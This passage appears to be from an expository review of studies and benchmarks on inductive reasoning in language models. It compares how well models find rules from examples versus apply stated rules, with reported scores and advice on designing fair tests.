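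A right answer is also ambiguous, because a model may give it without being able to state the rule. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on rules that turn one list of digits into another, with five examples of each rule. One rule replaces each of the first two digits with the sum of the second and third, so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. In one task the model had to state the rule, and in another it had to give the output for a new list. With lists of three digits, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41 per cent of the time but gave the right output 68 per cent of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44 and 79 per cent.

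A model can get the output right without finding the rule, by adjusting a similar example. If it has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7], then [11, 11, 7] is a natural guess for [3, 4, 7]. Li and colleagues found that models did better when the examples included some that were very similar to the new case. Stating a rule may also be harder than using it. To check this, they altered one example so that it broke the rule, and both of GPT-4o's scores fell by about three quarters. They concluded that the two tasks were similarly hard, but the result mainly shows that both depend on the examples.

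### SolverLearner

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, separated the two steps by leaving the second to a computer. Their method, SolverLearner, works like this:

1. The model reads several inputs with their outputs, but not the rule that connects them.
2. It writes a function, a short piece of code in the programming language Python, that should turn any such input into the right output.
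3. A code interpreter, the program that runs Python, applies the function to new inputs.
4. The testers compare the results with the reference answers.

The interpreter carries out the function exactly, so a wrong result means the function is wrong. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), an earlier study, divided the work in a similar way. It reports that models proposed good rules for most of its datasets when a program applied them, but struggled to apply their own rules.

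One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks is addition in an unknown number base. The prompt gives the example 76 + 76 = 174, whereas in base 10 the sum is 152. In base b, 76 stands for 7b + 6 and 174 stands for b² + 7b + 4, so 2(7b + 6) = b² + 7b + 4. This simplifies to (b − 8)(b + 1) = 0, so the base is 8. A correct function converts both numbers from base 8, adds them and converts the sum back. For 36 + 33, the interpreter adds 30 and 27 to get 57, and returns 71, which is seven eights and one.

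The models also took a deductive version of the same test, in which the prompt stated the base and gave no examples. In a third version, the prompt gave eight examples but not the base, and the models had to answer the new question themselves, as in an ordinary induction test.

Cheng and colleagues used 20 rules: five number bases, five word orders (as in "phones mary finds"), seven ways of matching compass directions to coordinates, and three ciphers. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in versions from November 2023, and then Claude 3 Sonnet. With eight examples, GPT-4 wrote functions that answered every test question correctly for all 20 rules. The percentages for addition were:

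| Base | GPT-4, base stated | GPT-4, function | GPT-3.5, base stated | GPT-3.5, function | Claude 3, base stated | Claude 3, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0 | 100 | 33.0 | 57.1 | 71.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 69.7 | 100 | 11.7 | 46.2 | 18.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 11 | 55.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 33.4 | 9.5 |
| 16 | 81.9 | 100 | 29.4 | 100 | 86.8 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that models were remarkably good at induction and weaker at deduction, the opposite of what Bang and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT-3.5. Deduction was weakest with counterfactual rules, such as addition in base 9, which differ from the rules that are common in training data.

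### How far the SolverLearner result reaches

There is good evidence that these models had trouble applying unfamiliar arithmetic. In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 working functions and had it execute the code itself. It got 40 per cent of the base-8 sums and 15 per cent of the base-11 sums right, while the Python interpreter got them all right with the same code. Because GPT-3.5 had been given the complete rule, its errors can't have come from failing to find one.

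The other deductive scores are less reliable, because some prompts left out part of the rule. In the compass task, the model is in the middle of a room 500 units wide and has to give the coordinates of objects such as a chair to the east. The expected answer puts the chair against the wall, at (500, 250), but the prompt doesn't say that objects stand against the walls. GPT-4 scored 12 per cent even with the ordinary compass directions, and 100 per cent when the prompt also included eight examples. The low score was probably due to the missing convention about walls rather than an inability to deduce.

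On the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, GPT-4 scored 58 per cent with eight examples and no rule, 6 per cent with the examples and the rule, and 0 per cent with the rule alone. Stating the rule clearly and completely should not make a question so much harder, so the wording probably caused the low scores. On the word-order tasks, GPT-4 scored 100 per cent whether it had to find the rule or apply it. The evidence that it is weak at deduction is therefore strong only for arithmetic.

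A different problem with the claim about strong induction is that the sets of possible rules were small. A subject, a verb and an object have only six possible orders, and one example shows which is in use. For addition, the prompt told the model that the numbers were in some base, and the equation above fits only base 8. Base 8 therefore follows necessarily from the prompt, so finding it is deduction by the usual definition. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a single fitting rule, and they acknowledge that the addition task would become "overwhelmingly complex" if the rule could be anything.

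Base 8, Morse code and the Caesar cipher are unusual in everyday text, but textbooks explain them all, so a model could recognise one from its training without generalising from the examples. A function that is right for one base also answers every sum in that base, so a thousand correct sums in base 9 are closer to one success at induction than to a thousand. GPT-3.5's results on the seven compass systems were likewise all or nothing, with exactly 100 per cent on three and 0 on the other four. If we count rules instead of answers, GPT-4 found 20 out of 20, which gives a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 84 to 100 per cent.

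Writing code may also change the task. Given eight examples in base 10, GPT-4 got 86 per cent of the sums right when the prompt stated the base and 54.5 per cent when it didn't. GPT-4 can add in base 10, so most of that drop must come from failing to settle on the base. Yet it found the base when it had to write a function. Writing code can therefore help a model find a rule, as well as saving it from having to apply one.

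SolverLearner can also miss a rule that the model has found. Claude 3 did 71 per cent of the sums correctly when the prompt stated base 8, but the function it wrote under SolverLearner got none right. Claude 3 might have failed to identify the base, or it might have identified the base and written a faulty conversion. SolverLearner counts both as weak induction.

Stating the rule in ordinary language has its own drawbacks. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested models on language puzzles where code could not be used, and found that models often scored lower when they repeatedly revised a written rule than when they were given a plain prompt. The paper's explanation is that putting a rule into words loses small but critical details, and each revision loses more.

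### The same arithmetic with and without the rule

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of rules and reached the opposite conclusion. They changed the rules of arithmetic for simple sums in nine ways. Under one rule, the solver reverses the digits of each number, adds, and reverses the result, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322 and the answer is 223. Other rules swap the meanings of plus and times, add a constant to every result, or write the result in another base.

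Models mostly scored higher with the stated rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. GPT-4o-mini scored 71 per cent with the rule and 47 per cent with the examples, and Qwen2.5 72B scored 82 and 51. GPT-5, a newer and stronger model, was the exception, with 84 per cent from the rule and 88 per cent from the examples. It had closed the gap at least when given 512 examples, but with eight it scored 74 per cent.

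The results for single rules help to explain why the two studies disagree, because they show that whether a rule is harder to find or to apply depends on the rule. Qwen2.5 72B always received 512 examples, and sometimes the rule as well. On the digit-reversal questions, stating the rule raised its score from 25 to 85 per cent, so it had mostly failed to find the rule. On the questions that replaced a number with a value such as the cosine of 60 degrees, the score rose from 31 to 99.6 per cent. But when the rule was to write the result in another base, the score rose only from 36 to 44 per cent. Base conversion is hard even for a model that knows the base, and Cheng and colleagues' best evidence came from this kind of task.

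O'Brien and colleagues also showed that counterfactual rules are harder to find, as well as harder to apply. Qwen2.5 72B scored 29 per cent with eight examples when familiar signs had new meanings, but 96 per cent when letters replaced the signs, as in "5 A 4". The rules were equally new in both cases, but the letters had no usual arithmetic meaning for the model to set aside.

A few examples usually fit more than one rule: 2 + 2 = 4 is also true if the plus sign means "times". To see how often a model had followed a different rule that also fitted, O'Brien and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash turn each model's explanation into code, then ran the code on all the examples. Accepting every rule that fitted raised GPT-5's score by up to 59 percentage points when the model had seen a single example, but made almost no difference from 16 examples onwards. A test with very few examples and one reference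 answer can therefore badly underrate a model's induction.

### Larger sets of possible rules

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) controlled the number of possible rules by using short strings of letters. A rule might be that an "a" becomes a "b" when it follows a "b". In one class of rules, the condition refers to the input, so "baa" becomes "bba" because the last letter follows an "a" in the input. In another, it refers to the output so far, so "baa" becomes "bbb". A third class works from right to left.

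The difficulty depends on the size of the alphabet, the number of rules and the window, which is how many letters a rule takes into account. With four letters, a window of four and three rules, there are 256 possible conditions and about 2.8 million ways to choose three of them. The model has to write down the shortest set of rules that produces all the outputs, and each puzzle has only one such set. Hua and colleagues scored the replies in three ways:

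- Recall is the share of the true rules that the model stated.
- Precision is the share of the model's rules that are true.
- Compatibility is 1 if the model's rules reproduce every example, and 0 otherwise.

The three scores detect different failures. A model that made a separate rule for every example would have perfect compatibility but very low precision, because it would not have generalised at all.

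In the setting with 2.8 million combinations, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of six models. Its answers contained 63 to 73 per cent of the true rules, depending on the class, but its rules reproduced all the examples for only one to three of the ten puzzles in each class. None of the other models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, produced rules that did so for any puzzle. Near-perfect induction on Cheng and colleagues' 20 rules evidently did not carry over to larger sets of rules.

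As Hua and colleagues added new examples, compatibility fell almost to zero, whereas repeating the old examples to make the prompt equally long did much less harm. Extra examples should help a reasoner who finds rules by generalising, or at least do no harm. But the prompt told the models the class of rules and the window, and with that information the examples completely determine the transformation, which a known algorithm can find quickly. InductionBench is therefore partly a test of systematic search, like the addition task.

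InductionBench's overall scores also depend on how the puzzles are weighted. On a harder leaderboard with up to eight letters, o3-mini's average compatibility was 5.7 per cent when Hua and colleagues gave larger puzzles much more weight, and 33.9 per cent when they used the logarithms of those weights. Both figures date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about today's models.

### The best rule among several that fit

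Outside such puzzles, many hypotheses usually fit the observations, and a good reasoner has to choose among them. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models choose the simplest. They created hierarchies of fictional animals, hid some of the facts about them, and asked the models for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. For example, if Amy, Sally and Polly are cats and all three are cute, the single hypothesis "all cats are cute" explains why all three are cute.

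A reply was weakly correct if it explained all the observations and strongly correct if it matched the simplest set of hypotheses exactly. Sun and Saparov also gave each reply a quality score, which is the average number of times the explanations use each of the model's hypotheses, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In their example, the simplest set has three hypotheses and the explanations use each one three times, for an average of 3. Another set splits "all rodents are mammals" into separate claims about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses are used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3. A set that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

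Every model was right more than 80 per cent of the time with a single hidden fact and the smallest hierarchy. Scores dropped sharply with several hidden facts and more levels in the hierarchy. A revised version of the paper adds GPT-5.4, which did much better than the older Llama 3 70B. With small hierarchies, the stronger models almost always explained the observations but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Some low-quality replies gave an observation as its own explanation.

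This standard favours broad claims, a choice that is open to dispute. Someone with evidence only about rats and squirrels might reasonably prefer two narrow claims to one about all rodents, which could be false. A low quality score can therefore reflect caution, like ChatGPT-3.5's refusals to guess a swan's colour.

Probability is another possible standard. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent situations, such as a series of matches between players of unknown strength, and write a program for each that describes how the results come about. Running the program gives a probability for each possible answer, so a test can give a model credit for being suitably unsure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were further from the computed answers than those of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and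 older model. But the computed answers depend on each program's assumptions, and Gemini may have made different but equally sensible ones.

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the hidden rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games after seeing only a short record of play. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as one that let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90 per cent of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o, scored 55 to 65 per cent, while models trained to reason at length before answering scored below 25 per cent.

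Jin and colleagues traced the reasoning models' errors to three sources: choosing the wrong intermediate question, answering it wrongly, and stopping too early or too late. In their mathematical model of reasoning, each step brings the answer closer to the truth but also adds noise, so reasoning past a certain length makes the answer worse.

The comparison between the two groups of models was uneven. Two of the four reasoning models had only about 32 billion weights and a third was a "mini" version, while the other group consisted of full-sized models. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, also judged whether each stated rule matched the reference. A piece might appear only three times in a record, so many rules could fit the record but still count as wrong.

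Later results don't support a general claim that reasoning hurts induction. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, GPT-5 used its reasoning mode and did far better than the other models. The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) is a set of text games with hidden rules. Two methods designed for induction reliably improved the results of GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B on these games, but a general method that alternates thinking with acting did not.

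### Models that choose their own examples

Scientists choose which experiments to run, but the models in these tests mostly had to work with the examples they were given. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) let models gather their own evidence about 96 hidden functions, which included electrical circuits, ciphers and moving objects. A model could enter 10 or 20 inputs and see the outputs before it had to predict the outputs for new inputs. OpenAI's o3 was the best of 19 models, scoring over 70 per cent on most of the easy functions and about 40 per cent on most of the hard ones.

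The models did not make good use of the freedom to choose their inputs. Yin and colleagues compared a normal run with one in which the model saw the outputs only after its last input, so it couldn't adapt its choices. Three strong models did about equally well in both. On a "zigzag" cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent four of its ten inputs on single letters, which reveal nothing if the cipher rearranges letters.

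The test scores predictions, so it again mixes finding a rule with applying it. According to Yin and colleagues, extra inputs helped only a little on the physics tasks mainly because of poor calculation, which is a failure to apply a rule.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) avoided this by asking only for the rule. It adapted an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule is "any increasing sequence", but many people suspect "even numbers increasing by two" and propose 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules. Only a triple that breaks their hypothesis, such as 1, 2, 3, can show them that it is too narrow.

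In the new version, a model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and have to find that the rule is "animals" and not "vertebrates". GPT-5.2 found the rule in 75 of 100 games, and the best model without built-in reasoning found it in 41. Models that more often proposed examples outside their own hypothesis tended to do better. Only 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's proposals fit its own hypothesis, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without built-in reasoning.

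Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the games so that the first hypothesis would usually be too narrow. If a hypothesis is too broad, only examples that fit it can refute it. The scores therefore measure how well the models tested narrow hypotheses, which is only part of induction.

### Designing a test of both steps

A fair test uses the same rules in several conditions, so that a tester can locate the failure:

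| The model receives | The model gives | A low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | An answer to a new case | Trouble applying rules |
| Examples | A rule, which a program applies | Trouble finding or stating rules |
| Examples | An answer to a new case | Trouble with either step |
| Its own earlier rule | An answer to a new case | Trouble applying even a rule it proposed |

The first condition has to include every convention that the examples would reveal, which the compass prompt did not do. The second should allow both code and plain language, because a model can find a rule but fail to express it in one of those forms.

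More than one rule should fit the examples if the test is to measure induction rather than elimination from a short list. If 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, the rule could be to double the number, so 3 becomes 6, or to raise 2 to that power, so 3 becomes 8. The tester needs a standard for preferring one rule, such as the shortest in a given notation, and the prompt should state it. Otherwise, the model may fail because the examples don't determine the rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) criticises earlier tests for not verifying that the examples single out the intended rule.

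The marker then scores three things separately: whether the model's rule reproduces all the examples, whether it is the best rule by the stated standard, and whether the model's answer to the new case follows from its own rule. A model that gave powers of 2 as its rule and answered "8" would pass the first and third and fail only the second.

The test also needs rules that the model can't simply recall. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) has models infer features of a language's grammar from examples, without having to apply them. Once the models could no longer recognise the language, they defaulted to the features most common among the world's languages. Disguising the text with a cipher does not always prevent recognition, because a cipher that keeps the language's alphabet also keeps its accents and other marks, which can reveal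 the language.
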